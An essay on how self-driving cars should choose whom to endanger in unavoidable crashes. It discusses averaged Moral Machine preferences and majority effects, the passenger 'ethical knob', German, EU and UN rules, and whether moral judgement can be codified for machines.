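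On the road, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and chooses the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues intended this only as a last resort, for cases where the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't dictate an answer. They also proved that every common voting rule would accept the highest-scoring outcome as a winner, so it doesn't matter which of these rules the engineers choose. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) likewise proves that many efficient voting rules exist for models of this kind and that they all select the same option. The important decisions are therefore who votes and which 23 numbers describe an outcome.

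A small example shows what the averaging can do. Three voters have these weights:

| Voter | Death of a child | Death of an older person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −7 | −1 |
| Average | −3 | −1 |

The car must hit either one child or two older people. Voters 1 and 2 score the child's death at −1 and the deaths of the two older people at −2, so each would spare the older people with a probability of 84%. Voter 3 would almost always spare the child. In a vote, sparing the older people would win with about 56% support. But averaging the three voters' weights gives a score of −3 for the child's death and −2 for the deaths of the older people, so the car kills the two older people.

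In this model, voter 3's large weights mean that the voter's answers are predictable, not necessarily that the voter cares more. Someone who mechanically spared the child in every scenario would also get large weights. Such reversals seem to be rare with real data. When Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a simulated vote among the individual models, the two picked the same winner in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten.

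Those figures measure only the averaging step, so they are less reassuring than they look. The average can match the models closely even if the models are inaccurate descriptions of the voters. In a test with invented voters whose true weights were known, 30 answers per voter led to the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92.4%. The real voters gave about 14 answers each, which is too few to determine 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite later work that improves the models by assuming that voters resemble one another.

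### What a majority preference would do on the road

Suppose the average weights slightly favour sparing women, because 55% of voters do. The car always chooses the outcome with the higher score, so this slight preference becomes an absolute rule, and the car kills the men whenever two groups differ only in sex. In a thousand such crashes every victim would be male, although 45% of voters would have spared the men. Given the other preferences the Moral Machine recorded, the car would also kill a homeless person to spare an executive whenever everything else was equal.

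Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether a car should consider gender and profession when it decides who dies. Engineers could easily remove both factors, and German law would require them to, but whoever removes them makes a moral decision before counting the votes. Age is harder because the public's preference for sparing children is strong, and a ban on using age would override it. Awad and colleagues expect a government that imposes such a ban to face a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

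Using public preferences also requires deciding whose votes to average. The countries in the cluster analysis had between 101 and 448,125 participants each, so a simple worldwide average would give the largest group more than 4,400 times the weight of the smallest. Separate averages for each country would avoid this, but then a car might choose a different victim after crossing from Germany, in the Western cluster, into France, in the Southern one.

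Minorities do badly even within one country. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied the averaging step in a simplified population of two groups, each with uniform views. They represent each group's weights as an arrow of the same length. The wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree, and the average points somewhere in between. On their formula, a 30% minority gets its way in less than 30% of the disputed cases, and its share falls as disagreement grows. It wins about 26% of them if the groups disagree about half of all cases, but only about 12.5% if they disagree about five-sixths.

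People can also misreport their views. If the majority knows which way the average is leaning, it can exaggerate until the average matches its true preferences exactly, and the minority can't stop it. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two sides reach a stable position, in which neither gains by changing its answers, the majority wins every disputed case. Moral Machine players had little reason to misreport, since their answers wouldn't control any cars. They might have a reason if a government announced that it would use their future answers to program every car.

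Feffer and colleagues discuss several alternatives to averaging people's weights. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their model, but it lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using that person's weights also removes the incentive to lie, and it gives a 30% minority its way 30% of the time. Economists have disliked this method because it leaves too much to chance. For cars, a new draw for every crash would be a lottery over victims, while a single draw for the whole fleet would let one stranger's views decide every crash.

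### Can a vote make a rule right?

Johannes Himmelreich argues on philosophical grounds for consulting the public. People disagree about which moral principles are true, so an answer that relies on one set of principles is unlikely to win the broad acceptance that Himmelreich thinks it needs. A trolley case is about what one person should do, but, as Keeling quotes him, "what we in fact face is a social choice". Society needs a compromise between people with different values, which a philosopher's judgment about a trolley case doesn't provide.

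Keeling agrees that acceptance is necessary but denies that it is enough. In the technical sense, a problem is one of social choice if its answer depends only on people's preferences, so that a suitable procedure can combine everyone's rankings of the options into a ranking for the society. If programming cars were such a problem, no collective ranking could be mistaken. But if the public voted for cars to follow an immoral rule, its immorality would still be a reason to reject it. And if killing is worse than letting die, that is a reason for a car's program to reflect the difference, regardless of poll results.

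Keeling also doubts that people reject rules just because they rest on moral arguments. The case for laws that punish theft and murder is partly moral, and nearly everyone accepts them. The comparison is somewhat weak, because hardly anyone thinks murder is permissible, while well-meaning people disagree about whether a car should swerve into one person to save three.

Keeling seems right on the main point, and the Moral Machine illustrates it. Most of us wouldn't think it acceptable for a car to run over a convicted burglar to save a dog, even after learning that forty million responses favored it. But Himmelreich's argument survives in a narrower form, which Keeling more or less concedes. Moral argument may rule out some criteria, such as ranking people by social status, and still leave several that a decent person could defend. Cars can follow only one at a time, and a vote among the defensible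 ones is a reasonable way to choose. Someone still has to decide which criteria are defensible. Kirchmair wants legislators to settle the question, and warns that just asking laypeople what they think is right could be misleading.

### A knob on the dashboard

Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2017 that passengers choose the criterion. Their car would have an "ethical knob" that runs from altruist, which favours people outside the car, through impartial, which counts everyone equally, to egoist, which favours the people inside. The manufacturer would only have to make sure the car obeys the setting.

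The knob in effect sets a weight w on the occupant's death. At the crossing, hitting the pedestrians scores 0.9 expected deaths, hitting the cyclist 0.7 and hitting the wall 0.5 × w. At the impartial setting, w is 1 and the car hits the wall, as it does at any altruist setting. If the passenger turns w above 1.4, the wall scores worse than 0.7 and the car hits the cyclist.

The knob is attractive because people disagree about these choices, and it lets each of them act on their own conscience, as drivers do now. It also gives the decision to someone whose own life is at stake, and the law often declines to punish people for saving themselves. But that leniency, like the excuse for Welzel's official, depends on the distress of the moment, which a passenger who sets the knob to egoist at home beforehand doesn't feel. Kirchmair's objection to companies deciding in advance who dies applies to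 private individuals too. Bonnefon and colleagues also ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks one version of the program is to blame for the harm it does.

The people with the most to lose from an egoist setting, such as cyclists, are outside the car and have no say in it.

### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who argued from self-interest that the car at the crossing should hit the wall, also argued in 2017 that passengers would be better off if they could not choose the criterion. They compared letting passengers choose to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

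Suppose Ana and Ben each own a car and often walk near the other's. If both cars minimise deaths, each owner has a 4 in 10,000 lifetime risk of dying on the road. Switching a car to protect its owner lowers the owner's risk by 1 in 10,000 and raises the other person's by 3 in 10,000. These numbers are invented.

| | Ben's car minimises deaths | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's car minimises deaths | Ana 4, Ben 4 | Ana 7, Ben 3 |
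| Ana's car protects Ana | Ana 3, Ben 7 | Ana 6, Ben 6 |

If Ben's car minimises deaths, Ana lowers her own risk from 4 to 3 by setting her car to protect her. If Ben's car protects him, the same choice lowers her risk from 7 to 6. Ben reasons in the same way, so both choose protection and end up with a risk of 6, when they could both have had 4. Neither can solve this alone, because whoever switches back first faces a risk of 7. A law requiring every car to minimise deaths would bring both risks down to 4. Gogoll and Müller conclude that even selfish people should want such a law.

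The surveys fit only half of the prisoner's dilemma account. People did praise cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, while wanting to buy cars that would protect the passenger. But people trapped in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that frees them, and in survey 6 average support for government regulation was only about 42 out of 100, even when participants imagined being alone in the car and dying to save ten pedestrians.

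Some of them may not have seen that they would gain from the law, and others may have noticed that they wouldn't. Suppose Ben drives and hardly ever walks, so that Ana's protective setting raises his risk by only 0.5. If both cars protect their owners, his risk is 4 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, which is better than the 4 he gets under the law. Ben is then not in a prisoner's dilemma, and he has no selfish reason to support the compulsory setting. Gogoll and Müller could ask Ben to imagine not knowing whether he will be a driver or a pedestrian, but they would be asking him to be impartial, and a selfish man who knows his own habits can refuse. The better argument for the law is that Ben's extra safety comes from putting people who walk at greater risk.

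In a robotaxi, the company picks the setting unless it lets passengers choose in the app. A company competing for customers faces much the same temptation as Ana, because protecting passengers helps to sell rides and most of the risk falls on people who aren't customers. If one company advertised that its cars put passengers first, its rivals would feel pressure to do the same. A compulsory setting would be easier to enforce on robotaxis than on millions of privately owned cars, since a regulator could inspect the software of a few fleets.

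## What does the law allow to be decided in advance?

Germany was the first country to legislate on what an automated car may do when every option endangers somebody's life. Parliament passed the law in 2021. Four years earlier, an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport minister and chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, had published rules for automated driving. Kirchmair quotes the commission's rules on dilemmas and compares them with the statute.

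### Two rules from 2017

Rule 8 covers genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The commission thought these depend too much on the particular situation to be clearly standardised or programmed in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It reasoned from criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may afterwards find that the driver was not culpable, given the special circumstances of the case. The commission doubted that anyone could readily turn such verdicts into a general rule made in advance, and therefore into a program.

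The argument is right about excuses, since excusing any number of drivers for swerving would not show that cars ought to swerve. But it supports only part of Rule 8. "Minimise expected deaths, counting everyone equally" is a clear standard that engineers can program. The criminal cases show only that its justification must come from elsewhere. "Ethically unquestionable" is also a very high bar. People often question a city's decision to set its speed limit at 50 km/h instead of 30, which accepts some extra deaths in advance.

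Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims, which means justifying some people's deaths by the survival of a larger number. However, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" under the rule. People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

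A car programmed to reduce the number of people it hurts would probably sometimes have to hit one person instead of three, which looks very much like offsetting lives. The commission's members could not agree on how to explain this. Their report cites a constitutional ruling against sacrificing innocent people, then suggests that a program which minimises the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity, because nobody knows yet who the victims will be. In the next paragraph, the commission refuses to conclude that lives may be offset in an emergency and rejects any duty to sacrifice oneself for others. It then finds that minimising harm might be permissible when several lives are already in imminent danger, but admits that the experts disagreed.

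### The hijacked aircraft

The ruling that divided the commission dates from February 2006, when Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a power that parliament had created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a passenger plane if someone was about to use it as a weapon against people on the ground. The judges held that the state would be treating the passengers and crew, who were victims themselves, as mere objects if it killed them to save others. That violated their right to life in combination with the first article of the constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. The passengers would probably have died within minutes anyway, but the constitution protects a life however little of it is left. The judges did not have the same objection to shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board.

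If the ruling applied directly to cars, the state could hardly order them to hit one person to spare three. But the two cases differ in several ways, most importantly in timing. A minister who orders the air force to fire knows which plane will be hit, and the people it carries are already on board. An engineer writes a car's program before anyone is in danger. If the program lowers everyone's risk, everyone, including the people it will later kill, has a reason to want it.

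The commission made this argument only for programming that reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". That condition is stricter than the argument requires, which is only that everyone's risk falls. Suppose that without any rule, everyone in a town has a lifetime risk of 10 in a million of dying in a dilemma. A fewest-deaths rule cuts this to 4 for people who usually travel with others, but raises it to 12 for a courier who always cycles alone and is therefore usually the smaller group. The courier has no selfish reason to accept the rule. If the courier's risk had instead fallen to 9, everyone would have been safer, but the rule would still have failed the commission's test because the reductions were unequal.

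Kirchmair adds that road users form a "hazard community" because they all face a similar risk from traffic, unlike the passengers on a hijacked plane and the spectators in the stadium below. The argument seems fair for drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who often switch roles, but less convincing for someone sitting in a café when a car comes through the window.

Kirchmair also argues that the two cases differ in certainty, because shooting down an airliner kills practically everyone on board, while a swerving car only puts people at risk. Kirchmair finds some support in a case about the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, when Russian forces pumped in gas to overpower the hostage-takers and many hostages died. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of the gas, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it, but found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning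 the rescue badly. As Kirchmair concedes, the gas was also meant to save the people it endangered, which is not true of a car that swerves into a cyclist.

Kirchmair concludes from this that a car's program often compares chances of avoiding harm and does not offset lives. This distinction weakens when many cars run the same software. If the situation at the crossing occurred a thousand times, a program that always chose the wall would kill about 500 occupants, and one that always braked would kill about 900 pedestrians. The designers could know these totals in advance, even if they couldn't predict any single crash. Kirchmair is also inclined to protect the larger group when the smaller one is almost certain to die. Uncertainty about whether the smaller group will die then no longer supports the case for programming, which rests instead on the victims being unknown when someone writes the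 code.

### Three clauses and a decree

Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added by the 2021 Act, requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system. Three clauses govern what that system does.

Under clause (a), engineers must design the system to avoid and reduce harm, but the clause doesn't specify how to measure harm. At the crossing, engineers who followed Harsanyi would program the system to choose the wall, those who followed Rawls would program it to brake, and both could claim to comply.

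Clause (b) applies when the car cannot avoid harming one of several different "legal interests", a German term for things the law protects, such as life, health and property. The system must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. A car that has to hit either a parked van or a person must therefore hit the van. The right choice is less obvious if one path is certain to break somebody's legs and the other carries a 2% risk of killing somebody else. A strict reading of the clause favours breaking the legs. The Munich planner could not apply that reading, because its harm score counts a serious injury the same as a death.

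Clause (c) covers true dilemmas, in which the car will harm one person or another. The system may not weight people by personal characteristics, which rules out preferring women to men or executives to the homeless, regardless of what Moral Machine players prefer. The number of people in each group is not a personal characteristic, so the system may count them.

Age can cause trouble even in a program that values every life equally. An eighty-year-old is far more likely than a thirty-year-old to die from the same impact, so a car that estimated this accurately and minimised expected deaths would steer towards the thirty-year-old. The thirty-year-old's lawyer would call that weighting by age, even if an engineer might call it measurement. The safest course is to leave age out, as the Munich group did.

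The government added a further rule by decree in June 2022, prompted by the Mercedes remark about saving the person in the car. If a car can protect its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it must not rank those people's protection below the occupants'. This outlaws the egoist settings of the ethical knob. The impartial setting is still allowed, and so is an altruist one, because the decree does not forbid ranking the occupants last.

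Parliament left out the rest of Rule 9. The Act contains no general ban on offsetting, and it doesn't require a car to save the larger group. It also doesn't prohibit a car from hitting an uninvolved person to save other people outside the car, since the decree only covers choices between outsiders and occupants.

### Which options remain at the crossing?

At the crossing, the car can brake but still hit three pedestrians walking against the light (A), swerve into a cyclist (B), or hit a wall and endanger its occupant (C). The Act and the decree restrict the criteria a program may use to choose among these actions, but they don't forbid any of the actions themselves.

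| Criterion | What the car does | Under the Act and the decree |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | C | Allowed |
| Maximin | A | Allowed |
| Brake and stay in lane | A | Allowed |
| Occupant first | B | Forbidden by the decree |
| Half weight for people crossing against the light | A | Doubtful |
| Weighted lottery | A, B or C | Probably allowed |

The half-weight rule is legally doubtful because it ranks these pedestrians below the occupant, although it does so for what they did rather than for being outside the car. Option B is almost ruled out. A car with the ethical knob hits the cyclist only if the weight given to the occupant is above 1.4, which the decree forbids. A lottery or an arbitrary rule, such as always swerving left, could still select B.

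Two programs can also behave identically when only one of them is lawful. If the knob counts the occupant's life 1.2 times, hitting the wall scores 0.6 and hitting the cyclist 0.7, so the car hits the wall, as it would on the impartial setting, but the weighting is still illegal. An investigator could not detect the violation from the car's path alone and would have to look at the cost function.

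The commission's rules would be more restrictive. Option B sacrifices a cyclist who was in no danger until the car turned. Option C sacrifices the occupant, who was also in no danger until then, and the commission refused to impose any duty of self-sacrifice. That leaves option A, which has the most expected deaths. The sentence about reducing the number of injuries, if one relies on it, would instead favor option C.

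The 2021 Act did not change the prevailing view in German criminal law that the number of people saved cannot justify a killing. An engineer who programs a car to steer into the wall may therefore comply with section 1e and still not know whether a prosecutor will bring charges.

### Should parliament have said more?

Kirchmair argues that the law has to contain numbers if it is to govern code. A human driver can work with a general instruction to avoid harm, but software needs a much more exact one. Without numbers in the law, manufacturers can choose between saving the larger group and staying in lane, as long as they respect the few limits in the Act and the decree.

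The legal basis for this complaint is the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to take precautions against deadly risks as well as to refrain from killing. Kirchmair thinks Article 2 neither forbids nor requires a rule that minimises deaths, but that a state has to justify whatever it does. A state that prescribes the rule is responsible for the deaths of the smaller group. A state that forbids it lets more people die than necessary, and a rule of never changing course or of choosing at random also leads to more deaths overall. If the state leaves the matter open, companies decide. On balance, Kirchmair thinks the duty to protect life may well favour saving the larger group.

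Some of the supporting arguments are weaker. Kirchmair says that the law already distinguishes by number, since it punishes genocide differently from murder. But genocide differs from murder in its intent to destroy a group, and someone can commit it by killing only a few people. The law of war is a better example because it weighs the number of civilian deaths, though against military advantage rather than other lives. Kirchmair also quotes Eric Hilgendorf, who led the commission's working group on unavoidable harm. Hilgendorf suspects that lawyers can keep treating one life as equal to any number of lives only while such decisions remain "textbook fictions".

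Most German legal scholars reject a fewest-deaths rule because they read the guarantee of dignity as a strict ban on offsetting one life against another. Iris Eisenberger took the same view in Austria, where the constitution contains no such explicit guarantee, but other Austrian lawyers disagreed. The position draws heavily on Kant. If the state selects someone to die because the other group is larger, it makes that person a means to other people's survival. The state also has a duty to protect the larger group, but the judges in the 2006 case held that it may do so only in ways that respect everyone's dignity. As in Foot's case of the judge and the hostages, the duty not to kill outweighs the duty to rescue.

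This is a serious argument against a law that prescribes the fewest-deaths rule, but a much less convincing defence of parliament's silence. The German constitution obliges the state to protect dignity as well as respect it, so if offsetting violates dignity, parliament should have stopped manufacturers from programming it. The state also can't stay out of the matter, because a federal agency has to approve each type of autonomous vehicle before it may drive on public roads. One day a manufacturer will submit a car that minimises expected deaths, and the agency will have to accept or refuse it without guidance from parliament. Kirchmair therefore seems right that the legislature should decide, even if one would want it to make the opposite decision.

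### The European clause

In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission considered these dilemmas but declined to offer a concrete solution, recommending that the public be involved. In 2022, the EU adopted binding rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets the conditions a fully automated vehicle must meet before a manufacturer can sell it in the EU. When there is an "unavoidable alternative risk to human life", the system may not weight people by personal characteristics. It also may not prioritize protecting the people inside the vehicle over those outside.

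So far this matches German law, but the regulation adds that the car's strategy for avoiding or mitigating a crash should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. At the crossing, that seems to favour hitting the wall, since a seat belt and a steel frame protect the occupant. But engineers would have to avoid counting vulnerability twice, because the cyclist's 0.7 risk of death already reflects the lack of protection.

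Giving vulnerable road users extra protection can also conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics. The regulation lists wheelchair users among the road users that a car must detect. A wheelchair user may be less able than other pedestrians to get out of the way, which is a reason for extra care, but disability is a personal characteristic. The two rules could be compatible if the car may use such facts to predict what will happen, but not to decide how much a person's life counts. The regulation is unclear on whether this reading is intended.

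EU Regulation 2022/1426 also does not settle whether a car should hit one person to spare three. It requires the system to "minimise risks" to occupants and other road users, which Kirchmair thinks could be read either way. The official guidance *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains the rules to manufacturers and approval authorities but gives no guidance on the part about emergencies. A 2025 document with the same title (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues) adds advice on testing but also omits that part. However, the regulation does require the manufacturer's safety analysis to cover how the system decides on emergency manoeuvres, and the authority can inspect this analysis, so an official could ask to see the criterion the system uses.

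The regulation does contain a number, but for a different purpose. It suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indication of acceptable safety. A fleet of 100,000 vehicles that each drove ten hours a day would run for 365 million hours a year, so it would meet this figure with about 36 deaths a year. The figure limits the total number of deaths but not how they are distributed among road users, so the fleet would still meet it if all 36 were cyclists.

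In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules but left the dilemma clause unchanged. The main change is that manufacturers may now sell unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, while other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. In return, a self-parking car must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in its path and may never exceed 30 km/h.

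At that speed a car that brakes hard still needs about five metres to stop, so it will have to go more slowly past pillars and parked vans. The rule in effect removes the dilemma by limiting speed, which is sensible in a car park but unworkable on a motorway.

### The UN rules and other countries

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, UN News reports in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules come in two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that Global Technical Regulation 26 is a shared standard for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which each decide whether to write it into their own law. UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, is meant to bind countries that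 approve vehicles before sale, including those of the EU. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments as a draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

The UN rules briefly address unavoidable crashes. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the January draft of the technical regulation, under which a car that cannot avoid a collision must "aim to mitigate its severity". The experts revised the parallel Regulation 185 before the vote, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) mentions no change on this point.

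At the crossing, "severity" could mean at least two things. If it means the total expected harm, the car should hit the wall. If it means the likely harm to each victim, the car should brake but hit the pedestrians, because each of them is less likely to die than the occupant or the cyclist would be. Guidance on the UN rules, including how they apply to critical situations, went to the forum's November session, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

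An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which Lexploria reprints, is closer to a rule against swerving into other people. The car must avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one". At the crossing, turning would cause another collision, so this duty does not require the car to turn.

The main test in the new UN rules is whether a car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for safer roads overall. The Act itself contains no rule about whom a car should protect when it can't protect everyone, although ministers could put one in the statement.

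Automated cars can meet an overall standard of this kind while shifting risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers kill 100 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and automated cars would kill 40 occupants and 30 cyclists. Total deaths would fall from 120 to 70, but cyclist deaths would rise by half. A regulator who wanted to prevent this would need a separate standard for each group.

China is writing its own regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's delegate said in January that the rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. In the United States, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on dilemmas in 2023. Arizona, for example, requires a driverless car whose system fails to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe. That is reasonable for a car with a broken sensor, but it doesn't help when a car is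 about to hit someone and has no room to stop.

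## Can moral judgement be written down as rules?

In Rule 8, the German ethics commission held that dilemmas depend too much on the particular situation to be standardised. Several philosophers believe the same about moral judgement in general. If they are right, no statute or cost function could be detailed enough to capture it.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, used this idea against autonomous weapons. They wanted an objection that better engineering could never answer, as it might answer a complaint about poor sensors. The legal scholar John Danaher, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out their argument roughly like this:

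1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that a set of rules could state all of it.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The first premise rests on the fact that computers follow instructions, and the second comes from moral philosophy. To reach a conclusion about weapons, Purves and colleagues also need a principle from just war theory, the philosophical tradition behind much of the law of war. The principle is that anyone who decides to kill in war must be capable of moral judgement.

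Engineers can program a machine to choose between two harms, and they can state beforehand what criterion it will use. A car can follow the rule "minimise expected deaths", for example. The claim is that any such rule will sometimes select the wrong action, and that a machine with only the rule won't detect the error.

### Why the exceptions might never end

The best-known source for the second premise is *Virtue and Reason*, a 1979 paper by the philosopher John McDowell. McDowell followed Aristotle in thinking that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He argued that however subtle the code, sooner or later "a mechanical application of the rules" will seem wrong to us. He thought good people handle these cases because upbringing and experience have taught them to see what a situation requires.

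Jonathan Dancy went further, arguing that moral thought doesn't depend on principles at all. This view, called particularism, rests on a claim about reasons that Dancy explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. A feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. If an object looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe the object is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way.

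Suppose an automated car is behind a slow cyclist, and overtaking would get the passenger home five minutes sooner. The time saved counts in favour of overtaking. Now suppose the passenger is going home to beat up a neighbour. The time saved now counts against overtaking, because it gives the neighbour less time to get away. A particularist would insist that the five minutes are no benefit at all in this case, rather than a small benefit outweighed by a larger harm.

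An engineer who knew about such passengers could add an exception, so that saving time counts in favour unless the passenger intends to hurt someone. But the next passenger may be a police officer on the way to shoot a gunman who is firing at a crowd. The exception therefore has to cover only people who intend to hurt someone without justification. "Justification" is a moral word, so the program can apply the new rule only if it can already tell justified violence from unjustified violence, and that is the ability the engineer was trying to write down. (A real car would know nothing about either passenger's plans, but better information wouldn't remove this difficulty.)

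A utilitarian can answer McDowell that the rule "do whatever produces the most well-being" has no exceptions, and that anyone who thinks it wrong to follow the rule is mistaken. This answer is consistent, but it implies that a surgeon with five dying patients should kill a healthy one for organs whenever that really would produce more well-being. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a more complicated code, which McDowell challenges them to complete.

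### Duties that can lose

In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a compromise. He listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises, being just, showing gratitude and not harming people. Each duty always counts, but the others can outweigh it. Someone who breaks a promise in order to save a life does the right thing, even though the promise counted against it.

Ross could say that the case of the violent passenger changes only a superficial reason. Saving time matters because it usually benefits somebody, and here it would help somebody do harm. The duties to benefit people and not to harm them still apply in the same way. Dancy doubts that even basic duties always give us a reason to act on them. If you have promised not to keep your next three promises, it is hard to say what the next promise gives you a reason to do. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but Dancy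 denies that this is any reason to do it.

Even if Ross is right about the duties, his list gives engineers the terms of a cost function without the weights. Ross thought that a person could only study the situation and form a considered opinion about which duty mattered more. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), therefore class Ross as a believer in principles about the separate duties but as something close to a particularist about what to do overall. At the crossing, everybody agrees that each possible death counts against an action, but they disagree about how these considerations combine.

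Reversals, however, cause less trouble for a programmer than for Ross. If t is the time saved, the program can add w·t to an action's score and set w to +1 for most passengers and −1 for those who intend unjustified harm. A rule then determines when saving time counts for an action and when it counts against it. Ridge and McKeever argue more generally that reasons can vary with context in a way that somebody could write down. Their example is Kant, who on their reading thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act if the moral law permits that happiness, and otherwise counts for nothing.

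Dancy answers that any principles that held across all this variation would be "cosmic accidents". But an engineer could still use an accidental rule if it were true. The second premise therefore depends on McDowell's claim that the exceptions never run out, which Dancy's reversals do not establish.

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, tried to get the missing weights from experts. Hooker and Kim describe one of the Andersons' cases in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. A patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable, and a care system must decide whether to tell its overseer. The Andersons scored each option on three duties. Telling the overseer gets 0 for avoiding harm, +1 for benefiting the patient and −2 for respecting the patient's autonomy. Keeping quiet gets 0, −1 and +2. Medical ethicists think the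 system should keep quiet. The Andersons' software derived a general rule from a set of such verdicts, which is that a system should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and either causes any harm or gives up a serious benefit.

That rule makes explicit a balance that Ross left to judgement, but only for one narrow kind of decision. Hooker and Kim object that the value of autonomy would have to change with the number of people who benefit. If framing an innocent manager for fraud would benefit 10,000 shareholders by one point each, the program would need to score the violation at −10,001 to forbid it, whereas −2 would be enough with one shareholder. This objection works against a program that adds up scores, but the rule in the medical case doesn't add them, because it gives no grounds for overruling a fully autonomous patient however large the benefit.

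Their other objection, which is more serious for cars, is that the method has nothing to learn from when the ethicists disagree. The Andersons respond that machines should not be allowed to decide such cases. Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is also a choice. A care system can at least call a nurse, but the car at the crossing will hit someone before anybody can answer.

### Could people learn "right" without a pattern?

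In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave a different argument against the second premise. They start from the way plain facts change our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act was wrong. We then learn that breaking it was the only way to save a life, and decide it was right. Later we find out that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first verdict.

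Children learn words like "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new acts, and other people mostly understand them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-moral terms, because the examples would give a child no guidance about the next case. They conclude that right acts must share such a pattern, since children do learn the words.

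One reply, which fits McDowell's view, is that perhaps only people who share certain concerns can see the pattern. We learn the word "funny" from a few hundred jokes, although nobody has found anything they all have in common except that they amuse people. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that "amuses people like us" is also a pattern, even if it describes the audience more than the jokes. A machine that learned how people react to jokes could then sort new jokes without finding any of them funny.

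Their argument seems to me fairly strong, but it shows only that a pattern exists, and the pattern may be far too long for anyone to write down. Grammar is a useful comparison. Ridge and McKeever observe that we can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even though rules govern grammar. Fluent speakers were doing this long before linguists wrote any of the rules, and most still couldn't state them.

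### What learned systems change

If children learn the pattern from examples, a machine might too, as Danaher argued against the first premise in 2015. A machine that learns from many sample cases can infer its own principles, so programmers don't have to state any. Danaher adds that engineers might one day copy a human brain in software, which wouldn't require stating moral principles either.

Purves and colleagues could reply that a trained network is still a set of instructions, since it multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order that a person could follow on paper. That is true, but "codifiable" can mean two things. If it means that people can state the rules, McDowell gives good grounds for the second premise, but the first is false because a network can follow a pattern that nobody can state. If it means only that some finite program gives the right answers, the first premise holds,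 but McDowell's argument no longer supports the second, because it was about codes that a person might draw up, not programs with a few hundred billion numbers in them. Purves and colleagues' argument needs a single meaning of "codifiable" that makes both premises true, and such a meaning is hard to find.

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, try to extend the objection to learned systems. They grant for the sake of argument that training could give a machine the morals of a nice teenager, who wants to do the right thing and manages it in familiar situations. But they deny that it could produce Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which includes knowing when to break a rule. In one example, you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, but a band you have wanted to see all your life is playing in a distant city. A wise adult might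 forgive you for going. They expect that a machine, like the teenager, would insist that you keep your promise.

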